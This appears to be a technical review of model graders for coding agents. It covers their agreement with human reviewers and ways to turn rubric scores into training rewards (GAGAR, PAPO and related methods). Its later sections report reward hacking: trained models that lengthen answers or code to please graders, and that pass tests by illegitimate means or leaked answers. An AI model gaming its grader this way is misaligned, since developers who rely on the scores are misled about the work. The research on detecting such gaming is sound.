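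Having graders vote has given mixed results. In a test on chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that repeated votes raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2 to 4 points. A panel of three different models reached 57%, compared with 60% for Gemini alone, because the weaker models outvoted it. Accuracy depended far more on the choice of model, ranging from 19% to 60%. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each set-up only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. They also warn that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", meaning that consistent scores may still measure the wrong thing.

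Rao and Callison-Burch let the grader answer "cannot assess", which would suit criteria that depend on code outside the patch. The file-permissions criteria may have been of this kind, because the class that applies the setting was in a file the grader couldn't see. Leaving an unassessed criterion out of the score is lenient, while counting it as failed marks the patch down for something the grader couldn't check.

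Giving the grader access to the repository deals with that cause, because the grader could then open the missing file. It could also run a syntax check, which would have caught the broken Astropy patch. Dong and colleagues' grader at Xiaomi works this way, though it is far slower than a single model call. Access doesn't correct a bad criterion, and a grader that explores the repository may look in different places each time. That could make its verdicts vary more, as extra reasoning did for GPT-5.4.

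## Do rubric scores match what human reviewers value?

A grader that scores consistently can still reward the wrong things. Researchers can check for this by comparing its verdicts with test results, with people's choices between two answers, or with maintainers' decisions to merge. These standards can conflict over a single patch. Suppose a patch fixes a parser bug by pasting the same twenty lines into three files. It passes the tests, and a developer will prefer it to a patch that doesn't run, but the maintainer sends it back because of the duplication. A grader that approves the patch matches the test results and the developer's choice but not the maintainer's decision.

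Many of the agreement figures for model-written rubrics, such as Gerek and colleagues' AUROC, measure agreement with test results. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* instead measures agreement with people's preferences. A study at Google and a newer project, Trace2Eval, address the narrower question of whether a model and a person reach the same verdict when both apply the same rubric.

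None of these studies uses rubric scores to predict merge decisions. METR collected maintainers' merge decisions but compared them with test results, not rubric scores. The maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, so even a very good grader would often disagree with them. The OpenHands critic predicted merges with modest success, but it was trained on records of whole runs and didn't apply a written rubric to patches.

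### Choosing between two answers

The preference study, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, uses about 500 choices that people made while programming in each of three settings. In autocompletion, a code editor offered two ways to continue the code. In instructed editing, the user highlighted some code and asked for a change. In chat, the user asked two models the same question. The team then gave thirteen model graders the same context and both answers, in both orders, and had them pick the better one.

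The table shows how often the graders picked the answer that the user had chosen. The first row leaves out pairs where the grader's choice changed with the order of the answers, and the third row counts those pairs as errors. The second row is calculated from the published rates.

| | Autocompletion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best grader, consistent verdicts only | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Share of pairs on which that grader was consistent | 82% | 57% | 36% |
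| Best grader, all pairs | 61% | 47% | 58% |
| Majority of three engineers | 83% | 67% | 70% |

The ICML 2026 version of the paper reports that even the best graders agreed with people only 6–18% more often than chance. Those figures match the first row, so they are the graders' most favourable results. The best chat grader on that measure, a model trained specifically for judging, gave a consistent verdict on only about a third of the pairs.

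The engineers did better than the graders in all three settings, although they had no more context than the models. But they judged only 30 pairs per setting. Their 70% in chat is 21 pairs out of 30, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, and the 12-point lead over the best chat grader could be chance. The 23-point lead in autocompletion is much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison also favours people slightly, because it compares the majority vote of three engineers with the judgment of a single model. The graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

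### What graders weigh differently from people

The team's tool, TRACE, tries to explain the disagreements:

1. GPT-4o looks at small batches of answer pairs and describes how the answers differ. Three engineers also write down why they preferred one answer to the other.
2. A model merges these observations into ten criteria for each setting.
3. GPT-5.1 decides which answer in each pair does better on each criterion, or calls it a tie.
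4. A statistical model estimates how strongly each criterion influences people's choices, and then does the same for each grader.

Write $x_i$ for the result on criterion $i$: 1 if answer B does better, −1 if answer A does, and 0 for a tie. The statistical model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose B})}{P(\text{choose A})} = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\beta_i$ is the weight of the criterion. The mismatch on a criterion is the grader's weight minus the people's weight. For GPT-5 and the quality of explanations in chat, the March 2026 preprint gives a mismatch of +0.355. A better explanation therefore multiplies the odds that GPT-5 picks an answer by 1.43 times as much as it multiplies the odds for a user ($e^{0.355} \approx 1.43$).

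Four of the graders gave significantly more weight to explanations in chat than people did. Users tended to choose the answer with less explanation. They also liked solutions that drew on knowledge of their field, which three graders undervalued. One grader gave too much weight to completeness in chat and two gave it too little, so the graders have no common bias there.

In autocompletion, five graders undervalued code that is explicit and easy to follow. In one example, the program had to compute, for each day in a list of share prices, how many consecutive earlier days had a price no higher than that day's. One completion set the first day's answer explicitly and started its loop on the second day, while the other covered every day in a single loop. The user chose the explicit version, but five of the eight graders that gave a consistent verdict preferred the compact one.

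The preprint counts 35 significant mismatches, while the conference version counts 8. The preprint counts pairings of one grader with one criterion, so the neglect of explicit code in autocompletion appears five times, whereas the conference version counts criteria. The 35 pairings involve 17 criteria, so the conference version probably also uses a stricter test. A stricter test would make sense because 13 graders and 30 criteria make 390 comparisons, and about 20 of them would pass a 95% threshold by chance. The preprint's test also treats the people's weights as exact, although they come from only about 500 choices per setting. The count of 8 is therefore the better one to use.

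These graders had no rubric, only an instruction to consider "relevance, accuracy, and style". A written rubric sets the weights in advance, so a grader's preference for explanations can't change how much they count. But if a model writes the rubric, the criteria and weights it chooses can reflect its own priorities. Instructions may not easily correct this, since adding the mismatched criteria to the graders' prompts didn't make the graders more accurate.

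The choices are also an imperfect guide to code quality. Someone accepting an autocompletion may look at it for only a few seconds, and a preference for short explanations in chat doesn't show how much documentation a maintainer wants in a patch.

### People and a model with the same rubric

In a pilot study of verdicts on bug fixes at Google, Shi and colleagues found that people agreed more when they shared a rubric. Each of the three original raters also graded the patches again with a colleague's rubric. A rater's two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, whereas two people using the same rubric reached 0.53 to 0.84. In this small sample, changing the rubric altered the verdicts more than changing the person did.

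The main test used 115 patches for 48 bugs that Google's automatic checkers had found, such as memory errors and conflicts between parts of a program running at the same time. Every patch made the failing test pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the known fix, and a developer revised it, with a second developer confirming the edits. Three of the researchers then used the rubric to label each patch valid or invalid, and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. Gemini graded the same patches with the same rubrics. The published rates imply these counts:

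| | Valid by consensus | Invalid by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini accepted | 41 | 22 |
| Gemini rejected | 3 | 49 |

Gemini agreed with the consensus on 90 patches, or 78%. Given how often each side said "valid", they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the grader covers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.78 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.57,$$

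where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The three people averaged 0.76 against the same consensus, but they had an advantage because they had helped to set it.

Gemini's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. Of the 52 patches it rejected, 49 were invalid, but 22 of the 63 it accepted were also invalid. Many of these errors were on patches that people had also found difficult. On the 81 patches where all three raters had agreed from the start, Gemini accepted 8 of the 46 invalid ones. On the other 34, it accepted 14 of the 25 that the raters eventually called invalid. A team could use a grader like this to discard bad patches, but people would still have to review the ones it accepted.

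Some of the disputes arose because the rubrics didn't say whether to tolerate unnecessary changes. The raters disagreed about this on nine patches, and it also caused nine of Gemini's 25 errors. When the developers revised the draft rubrics, they removed requirements they considered superfluous, including "changes must be minimal". Shi and colleagues propose a general rule that patches with unnecessary changes are invalid. This would probably make the verdicts more consistent, but it would also mean rejecting patches for harmless tidying.

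### How much depends on the fix and the human edit?

The researchers also tried giving Gemini less help. The table compares its verdicts with the same consensus each time.

| What Gemini received | Kappa, all 115 patches | Kappa, 81 undisputed patches | Share of valid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 93% |
| Unrevised draft | 0.38 | 0.52 | 66% |
| Unrevised draft written without a template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 82% |
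| The known fix and no rubric | 0.39 | 0.44 | 84% |

Over all the patches, the unrevised draft was no better than showing Gemini the known fix. It led Gemini to reject a third of the valid patches, largely because it required details of that fix that other valid patches lacked. Nearly all of the rubric's advantage therefore came from the human edit.

However, the comparison is biased towards the revised rubric, because the raters used that rubric to decide which patches were valid. If a developer had deleted a sound requirement by mistake, the raters would probably have accepted patches that broke it, and a grader using the draft would have been marked wrong for correctly rejecting them. The difference between 0.57 and 0.38 also amounts to only nine or ten patches.

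In the Google study, the model saw the known fix before writing every kind of rubric tested, so the results don't show how well the method works without one. This is a serious limit for live projects, where nobody has fixed the bug yet. Agentic Rubrics doesn't use a known fix, but Raghavendra and colleagues measured its success against tests rather than people's verdicts. The bugs in the Google study were also unusually well defined, and a request for a new feature leaves much more room for disagreement about what counts as valid.

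### Trace2Eval: people first, then the grader

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) graded finished work on a wider range of qualities. They rebuilt 129 tasks from records of people using coding agents in June and July 2026, including the files each person had started with. These tasks have no reference patch to compare against, so the score depends entirely on the rubric.

To choose what to grade, the researchers looked at the reasons people wrote for preferring one piece of code to another. People cited whether the code did what the user had asked in 58.5% of them, whether it ran in 33.8%, robustness (such as error handling) in 26.2%, architecture in 16.9% and clarity in 12.3%. Experts then settled on eleven dimensions, each graded 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy makes up 50% of the total score, code quality 35% and user experience 15%.

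The researchers made the human grades consistent before they adjusted the model:

1. Two annotators graded the same work independently and explained their grades. The researchers clarified the rubric and repeated this until they considered the agreement high.
2. A third annotator read both sets of grades and reasons, inspected the work, and set a reference grade.
3. A model grader applied the rubric. The researchers compared its grades with the reference and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, without changing the dimensions, the weights or the reference.

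This order makes sense because a grader fitted to inconsistent human grades would learn the inconsistency. On 56 pieces of work, the model matched the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a grade should be zero or higher, compared with 92.9% for the annotators. The researchers conclude that the grader can partly replace people.

The 93.0% is much less impressive than it looks. If 95 of 100 pieces of work deserve more than a zero, a grader that never gives a zero is right 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0. On the full scale from 0 to 2, the model's average kappa with the reference was only 0.173, compared with 0.542 for the annotators. The annotators' score is inflated, though, because the person who set the reference had read their grades. In a fairer, direct comparison of the graders, the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.341, and the model's kappa with them was 0.144. Even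 these results for the model may be too high, because the researchers seem to have measured agreement on the same work they used to adjust its instructions.

When agents revised their work using feedback from the rubric, their scores rose by 10 points on average, more than when they retried the original request. In one case, an agent had built the inner workings of a workflow manager but left only a placeholder for the user's screens, and the feedback led it to add working pages and forms. A user would value that repair. But the same rubric produced both the feedback and the new score, so the average gain mainly shows that agents can act on the feedback. It doesn't show that people would rate the revised work 10 points higher.

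### Agreement by dimension

Agreement varies widely between the dimensions. The table gives the kappa between the two annotators and the average kappa between the model and each annotator. With 56 pieces of work, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.1 or more, so small differences mean little.

| Dimension | Weight | Two people | Model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the user asked | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
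| Runs | 20% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Output data are genuine | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Readability | 7.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Robustness | 10% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Use of time and memory | 5% | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Cost of repair | 5% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Architecture | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Interface and interaction | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Presentation of information | 5% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Useful extra features | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 |

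The model agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other on architecture, on whether the output data were genuine, and on how information was presented. The architecture result is encouraging because tests reveal little about architecture. But people agreed only modestly on all three, so matching them is a low standard.

The model failed most clearly on dimensions where people did agree. The annotators agreed moderately about whether a program used too much time or memory, while the model did no better than chance. It was also far behind the annotators on whether the interface worked and whether the program ran at all, even though it could run the programs and look at screenshots. Its grades for whether the program ran averaged 0.16 above the reference, and Gemini was also too lenient in the Google study. These results support FrontierCode's practice of using ordinary programs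 to answer such questions wherever possible.

The two annotators barely agreed with each other on readability and robustness, so the model had hardly any human standard to match. The cause may be a lack of variety in the work more than a real dispute. If nearly every piece of work deserves the same readability grade, a few differences are enough to push kappa to zero, and the annotators' readability grades were always within one point of the reference. The model's kappa on robustness was exactly zero, which a grader would also get by giving every piece of work the same grade. Whatever the cause, the 0–2 scale did not reliably sort this work by readability or robustness. Both qualities matter to people, and robustness was the third most common concern in their written reasons.

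The TRACE results suggest that people may find readability easier to judge by comparing versions than by scoring them on an absolute scale. Two annotators couldn't score readability consistently, but users in the autocompletion data tended to choose the more explicit version, so their choices were still useful evidence about clarity. A narrower criterion might also help, because two reviewers may disagree about whether a file deserves a 1 or a 2 for readability and still agree that a function named `x2` needs a better name.

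In the direct comparison on useful extra features, the first two annotators agreed with each other better than the model agreed with either of them. Trace2Eval also reports that the model did better than people on this dimension, because its kappa with the reference was 0.135 and the annotators' was 0.123. That claim is misleading, since the annotators' kappa is low mostly because the third annotator, who graded this dimension 0.70 points higher on average, overruled them.

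### When a model grades its own kind

A model grader may also favour work like its own. This would matter when it compares an agent's patch with a person's, or ranks agents from several companies. In SWE Atlas, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 grades both other Claude models and other companies' models. Its verdicts closely matched human ones, but one overall figure isn't enough to tell whether the remaining errors favour Claude. Researchers could check this by comparing human and model verdicts separately for each company's agents.

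Precise criteria should limit any such bias. Checking whether a patch removed a duplicate function leaves much less room for taste than judging whether the code is elegant.

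## How does a quality score become a training reward?

Reinforcement learning for coding agents usually gives a patch a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. This teaches a model to pass tests, but not to prefer the cleaner of two passing patches. A grader's quality score can add that preference. The score has to be combined with the test results carefully, because a small change in the formula can make training discourage working code.

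### Credit within a group

The common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts the task several times.
2. The tests give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is the attempt's credit, which papers call its advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the text and commands in attempts with positive credit become more likely, and those in attempts with negative credit less likely. More credit means a stronger adjustment.

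If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar R$ is the group's average, the credit is

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R.$$

Many versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose three of four attempts pass. The average score is 0.75, so each passing attempt gets a credit of 0.25 and the failing one gets −0.75. The credit for passing is the same whether the attempt changed six lines or reformatted half the repository. If two of the three passing patches are sprawling and one is tidy, the sprawling ones together get twice as much credit as the tidy one. Training on tests alone can therefore reinforce sprawling patches just because they are common.

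If all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dong and colleagues drop such groups. *Orchard*, a Microsoft training framework (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), avoids them by running up to 16 attempts at a task and choosing eight, three to five of which passed.

### How GAGAR grades a group

In September 2026, Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi published GAGAR, which divides credit among passing attempts according to their quality. The grader is an agent. Once all attempts at a task have finished, it opens a workspace containing the task, the repository and every attempt's trajectory, patch and test results. It starts from a turn-by-turn summary, reads the parts that need a closer look, and can run its own checks. For every criticism, it has to cite a place in a patch, an event in a trajectory or the result of a check.

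The failed attempts give the grader context, since they may reveal a requirement that other attempts missed. The grader may also use a reference patch to understand the task, but similarity to that patch doesn't count as quality.

The grader first looks for attempts that relied on a leaked or external answer, and these get a reward of zero. It then scores the remaining passing attempts from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

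| Criterion | Weight | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 0.30 | Treating a symptom instead of the root cause |
| Precision | 0.25 | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
| Minimal changes | 0.20 | Unrelated refactoring, unneeded helper functions |
| No unintended side effects | 0.15 | Changes to unrelated behaviour, new risks in core code |
| Consistency with the codebase | 0.10 | A new mechanism where the project already has one |

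Each attempt falls into one of three tiers, and the weighted scores give an initial order only within each tier. An attempt reaches the top tier if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and has no severe process problem or unresolved regression. It falls to the bottom tier if it contains an unrequested rewrite or a workaround aimed at the tests, gets a 1 for its approach, or scores 2 or less on both minimal changes and side effects. All other attempts go in the middle tier. A patch with four 5s and a 3 for consistency has a weighted average of 4.8 but ranks below a patch with 4s throughout.

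Each attempt then gets a factor. In the top tier, the best attempt gets 1 and the others get 0.9. In the middle tier, the factors fall in equal steps from 0.85 for the highest rank to 0.4 for the lowest. Every attempt in the bottom tier gets 0.2.

The middle tier's factors depend only on rank, so they can exaggerate small differences. If the tier contains only two patches and the grader judges one slightly better, that patch gets 0.85 and the other gets 0.4, the same gap as between the best and worst of ten. The main safeguard is a tie option, which lets the grader give both patches the same factor.

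### Redistributing the credit

Multiplying each passing attempt's credit by its factor $f_i$ would favour the better patches, but it would also reduce the total credit for passing. GAGAR therefore scales the passing attempts' credits back up by a common multiplier $\lambda$:

$$A_i^{*} = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j} A_j}{\sum_{j} f_j A_j}.$$

Both sums cover only the passing attempts, and failing attempts keep their original credit. Suppose the three passing attempts in the group of four get factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4.

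| Attempt | Factor | Original credit | After the factor | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pass | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Second pass | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.283 |
| Third pass | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Failure | – | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| **Total for passes** | | **0.75** | **0.5625** | **0.75** |

Here $\lambda$ is 0.75/0.5625, or about 1.33. The best patch gets 2.5 times as much credit as the third, whose credit is still positive. Without rescaling, the passes' credit would total 0.5625 and the failure's would be −0.75, so training on this group would discourage the model's own behaviour more than reinforce it.

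In practice, Dong and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at 1.5, which takes effect when the passing attempts' average factor is below two thirds. The program then subtracts the group's new average so that the credits still sum to zero. Suppose only one of four attempts passes, and its patch is in the bottom tier. The uncapped formula would restore its full credit of 0.75, because there is no better patch to favour. With the cap, it gets about 0.36, so a poor patch can lose credit even when no other attempt passes.

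### Results at Xiaomi

The main experiment trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model with 310 billion parameters, on coding tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. The table compares the results of three training runs on DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer tasks, after 28 training steps.

| | Tests only | Factors without rescaling | GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 132.3 | 143.5 | 111.6 |
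| Tokens per attempt | 191,900 | 236,000 | 172,900 |

The 12-point lead over tests alone at that step overstates the benefit, because the tests-only run was already deteriorating. It had solved 58.5% at step 20. Its attempts then grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the researchers stopped the run at step 28. GAGAR peaked at 63.4% at step 44, about 5 points above the tests-only run's score at step 20. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59%, while GAGAR reached 62.5% at step 52.

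GAGAR's clearest advantage is therefore that training stayed stable for longer. That is useful, but the stability may have less to do with code quality than with the length of the attempts. A simple penalty for long attempts might also have delayed the decline.

The run without rescaling was unstable too. Its DeepSWE score fell from 56.5% to 48.8% between steps 18 and 20 and then recovered. Over 30 steps, its policy entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are, rose from 0.36 to 0.91, but only to 0.51 under GAGAR. The average training attempt grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 under GAGAR. These differences fit the explanation that the run had too much negative credit. With score swings this large, a comparison at a single step can depend heavily on luck, and Dong and colleagues report no repeat runs.

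Dong and colleagues also did not test a simpler remedy, multiplying the rewards by the factors before subtracting the average. The credits then sum to zero without rescaling. In the example, they would be 0.44, 0.29, −0.16 and −0.56, so the third working patch would get negative credit. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the instability they saw is not evidence against this approach. Their results show that removing credit without rebalancing is risky, but not that their redistribution is the best way to rebalance.

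Xiaomi also used GAGAR when training Flash and the larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro on a mixture of coding and other tasks. The final models solved 67.9% and 71.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, respectively. There was no matching run without GAGAR, so these scores show that the method works at a large scale but not how much it contributed.

### Did the code get better?

Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade the quality of attempts at 30 random DeepSWE tasks, with up to three attempts per task from each of the two main runs. The attempts were anonymous and in random order. At step 28, the average quality score was 4.03 out of 5 for GAGAR and 3.70 for tests alone. Among passing attempts, GAGAR's had an average win rate of 69.8%. The improvement was clearest in precision, minimal changes and side effects.

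Opus 5 was not the grader used in training, so the trained model hadn't just learned to satisfy one grader. But Opus 5 applied the same five criteria that determined the training credit, so the result shows only that a second model also rates the code higher on those criteria. It doesn't show that people prefer the code, because no maintainers or other developers reviewed the patches. Opus 5 also wasn't entirely independent, since it had been the grader in the first version of GAGAR.

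The win rate is also better evidence than the average scores, which include Opus 5's grades for failed attempts as well as passing ones. The tests-only run failed more often at that step, which may account for part of the 0.33-point gap.

This weakness is common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found that several studies measure their gains with the same tool they used in training. Some researchers have trained reward models, which score answers directly, to assess readability and maintainability. The review found no well-documented study that used such a model as a training reward and then checked those two qualities with independent tools.

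### Adding, gating and separate normalization

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using tests as the main reward for fixing issues whenever a repository has them, with other signals as support. There are several ways to give tests this priority, and they can treat the same group very differently.

For the same four attempts, a grader might score the quality of the three passing patches at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and the tidy but failing patch at 0.9. The table shows the credit each attempt would get under each method. The methods use different scales, so only the signs and proportions within a column matter.

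| Attempt | Tests only | Average of tests and quality | Tests as a gate | Separate normalization | GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, quality 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 1.5 | 0.333 |
| Pass, quality 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.5 | 0.283 |
| Pass, quality 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.133 |
| Failure, quality 0.9 | −0.75 | −0.30 | −0.525 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The simplest method is a weighted sum of the test result and the quality score. If tests counted for only 30%, the tidy patch that fails the tests would earn a reward of 0.63 and the clumsiest working patch only 0.58. When quality scores run from 0 to 1, giving the tests more than half of the weight ensures that a working patch always earns more than a failing one.

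*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar guarantee by keeping the scores inside narrow bands. For example, a wrong answer can earn from −0.05 to 0.05, and a right one from 0.95 to 1.05. The paper tests this on mathematics, with a reward model instead of a rubric. On four sets of problems with easily checked answers, a small model averaged 62.0% after this training, compared with 58.3% with the answer checker alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. Distinguishing between wrong answers helped more than distinguishing between right ones, which suggests that the quality of failed attempts is useful information for training.

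*GDPO* (2026) describes another problem with adding the rewards first and then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose correctness and quality are worth one point each, and a group has only two attempts. If one attempt earns both points and the other none, their credits are the same as if the first had earned only one point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a large lead and a small one. The paper's solution is to normalize each reward separately before adding them.

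**Gating.** A gate multiplies the test result by the quality score, so it works like a blocker in a rubric. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for visual output, uses a weaker gate that gives zero to code that fails to run or render and gives all other code its rubric score. A gate gives a model nothing for elegant code that doesn't work, but a working patch can still get negative credit, as the third patch in the table does.

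**Separate normalization.** Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, calculate one credit from correctness over the whole group and another from quality over the correct answers only, and add the two:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} + \frac{q_i - \bar q_C}{\sigma_C}.$$

$q_i$ is the quality score, and $\bar q_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the average and standard deviation of quality among the correct answers. The second term is zero for a wrong answer, so a wrong answer can't gain from a high quality score. It is also zero if fewer than two answers are correct. If every answer is correct, the first term is zero, but the model can still learn from the second.

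### What PAPO's experiments add

Tan and colleagues trained models on 20,000 mathematics problems. A 20-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning as fatally flawed, largely correct or fully correct, using a reference solution. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the best scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, were:

| Reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 46.3% |
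| Correctness as a gate, multiplied by quality | 46.7% |
| Separate credits, with quality normalized over all answers | 49.6% |
| Separate credits, with quality normalized over correct answers (PAPO) | 51.3% |

The gate was hardly better than rewarding correctness alone. Tan and colleagues explain that in mixed groups, the difference between right and wrong answers dominates the calculation, so quality has little effect. Using quality scores alone was much worse. The model exploited its grader, earning nearly full marks for longer and longer answers while its accuracy eventually fell to 2.4%.

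Replacing the quality score with a random one worked less well than rewarding correctness alone, so the gain didn't come just from breaking ties between correct answers. Rewarding longer correct answers helped briefly and then hurt. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons.

PAPO improves on GAGAR by letting a model learn from groups in which every attempt passes. GAGAR drops these groups, so a model can't learn to write cleaner code from tasks it has mastered. Such groups become more common as a model improves. With correctness as the only reward, the share of answers with zero credit rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while PAPO kept it at around 44%.

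However, PAPO can penalize a correct answer. In mathematics this is often reasonable, because a right answer with fatally flawed reasoning was probably a lucky guess. But a clumsy patch that works is usually still useful to a developer, and penalizing it makes sense only if the grader's objection is sound. GAGAR is safer when the grader is unreliable, because a low grade for quality can at most shrink a working patch's positive credit.

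Tan and colleagues didn't test PAPO on agents that use tools over many steps. PAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but that is weak evidence of how it would affect patches to whole repositories. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) also gives quality credit only to correct answers, in tasks that combine images and text. Its judge ranks the correct answers together, allowing ties, and each answer's credit depends on the share of comparisons it wins.

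Evidence from coding agents suggests that rubric rewards may add few solved tasks when the baseline is strong. Peng and colleagues rewarded whole runs with a seven-part rubric that gave 85% of the weight to how well the agent checked its own work. The model solved 69.7% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% after training on test results with balanced groups, a difference of three tasks.

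### When normalization magnifies noise

Dividing by the standard deviation is risky when patches are about equally good. Suppose three passing patches score 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82. After normalization, their quality credits are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, the same as if they had scored 0, 0 and 1. Gerek and colleagues found a typical random error of 0.02 when a grader marked the same patch again, so a difference this small can easily be noise.

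Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2 model with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as a reason for not dividing by the standard deviation that, in a group where every attempt is equally correct, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". Yao and colleagues also found that normalization can amplify a grader's noise, which is one reason they discard groups whose scores are too similar.

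GAGAR doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but its rank-based factors can still exaggerate differences. PAPO's three-level scale avoids differences as small as 0.02 and makes grading mistakes less frequent, but it doesn't reduce the effect of each mistake. If seven of eight correct answers get full marks and the grader wrongly gives the eighth a half, that answer's quality credit is about −2.5.

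### The cost of grading during training

Training needs new grades at every step, whereas a benchmark only needs to grade an agent's patches once. When Claude Opus 5 graded for GAGAR, each group took about 2,000 seconds on average. Dong and colleagues then trained their own grader, starting from MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and it took about 600 seconds per group. Grading 100 groups one after another would still take nearly 17 hours.

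Running graders in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The grader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is also large, with 1.02 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as the Flash model it was grading. Because it compares all the attempts, it can't start until the slowest one has finished. The training system uses the waiting time to generate attempts at other tasks. If a grading result is unusable, for example because a passing attempt is missing from the ranking, the group keeps its original credit from the tests.

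PAPO's grader needs much less compute because it reads a single written solution, and only when the answer is correct. But using less compute for grading can reduce what the model learns. When Tan and colleagues switched to a 120-billion-parameter grader and a five-level scale, the best OlympiadBench score rose from 51.3% to 54.7%, though it's unclear which change mattered more because they made both at once. In Yao and colleagues' early experiments, rubrics written during training by a relatively weak model led to worse results than tests did.

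## What happens when agents are trained against a rubric?

A rubric score can be accurate enough to compare agents and still be a poor target for training. Suppose one criterion for the parser task requires a test of the reported bug. Before training, patches with such a test are usually better, because an agent that writes one has normally understood the bug. But an agent can also earn the points with a test that checks nothing important, if the grader doesn't notice. A few tests like that hardly change a benchmark average, but training rewards each one, so the model writes more of them and meeting the criterion gradually stops being evidence of quality.

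Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a grader's score $J$ into three parts:

$$J = r + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r$ is the true quality of the work, $B$ is the effect of the grader's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r$ stays level or falls. Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so experiments need a substitute, such as a stronger grader, human ratings, or a bias the researchers planted.

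### Three tests of a grader

Alibaba's Qwen team writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a training grader must be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wanted, and hard to game. The team argues that most existing graders meet only two of these requirements.

| Grader | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly well |
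| Model grader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The table slightly oversimplifies the pattern. METR's maintainers refused some patches that their own projects had merged, so expert review is not perfectly faithful either. The Qwen team's own results, described below, show a model passing tests by illegitimate means in more than a quarter of its attempts. The table still explains why so many systems combine tests with a rubric, since each is stronger where the other is weak.

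### Grading web pages by using them

The Qwen team's rubric experiments concern web interfaces, where code can run without errors and still produce an ugly or unusable page. For 671 tasks, the rubrics averaged 25.9 criteria across six dimensions:

| Dimension | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Functions | 37.7% |
| Content | 19.0% |
| Visual quality | 13.3% |
| Layout | 12.9% |
| User experience | 9.3% |
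| Technical quality | 7.2% |

The first grader was static. It received the source code and still screenshots of the page, and scored each criterion from 0 to 10. It ranked eight models much as people did. The published correlations imply that one version of the grader ordered three of the 28 possible pairs of models differently from people, and another version ordered four differently.

On individual comparisons, however, the graders agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. Ties may partly explain this low figure. The version that ranked the models better did worse on individual comparisons. Such errors matter less in a benchmark, where they average out over hundreds of tasks, than in reinforcement learning, which assigns credit by comparing attempts at the same task.

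When the team used static graders as the reward, the models learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long code for the pages' appearance and behaviour. A static grader can't operate a menu, so whether the menu opens has to be judged from the code, and more code probably makes it seem more likely that it does.

The team's alternative, an interactive grader, works in three stages:

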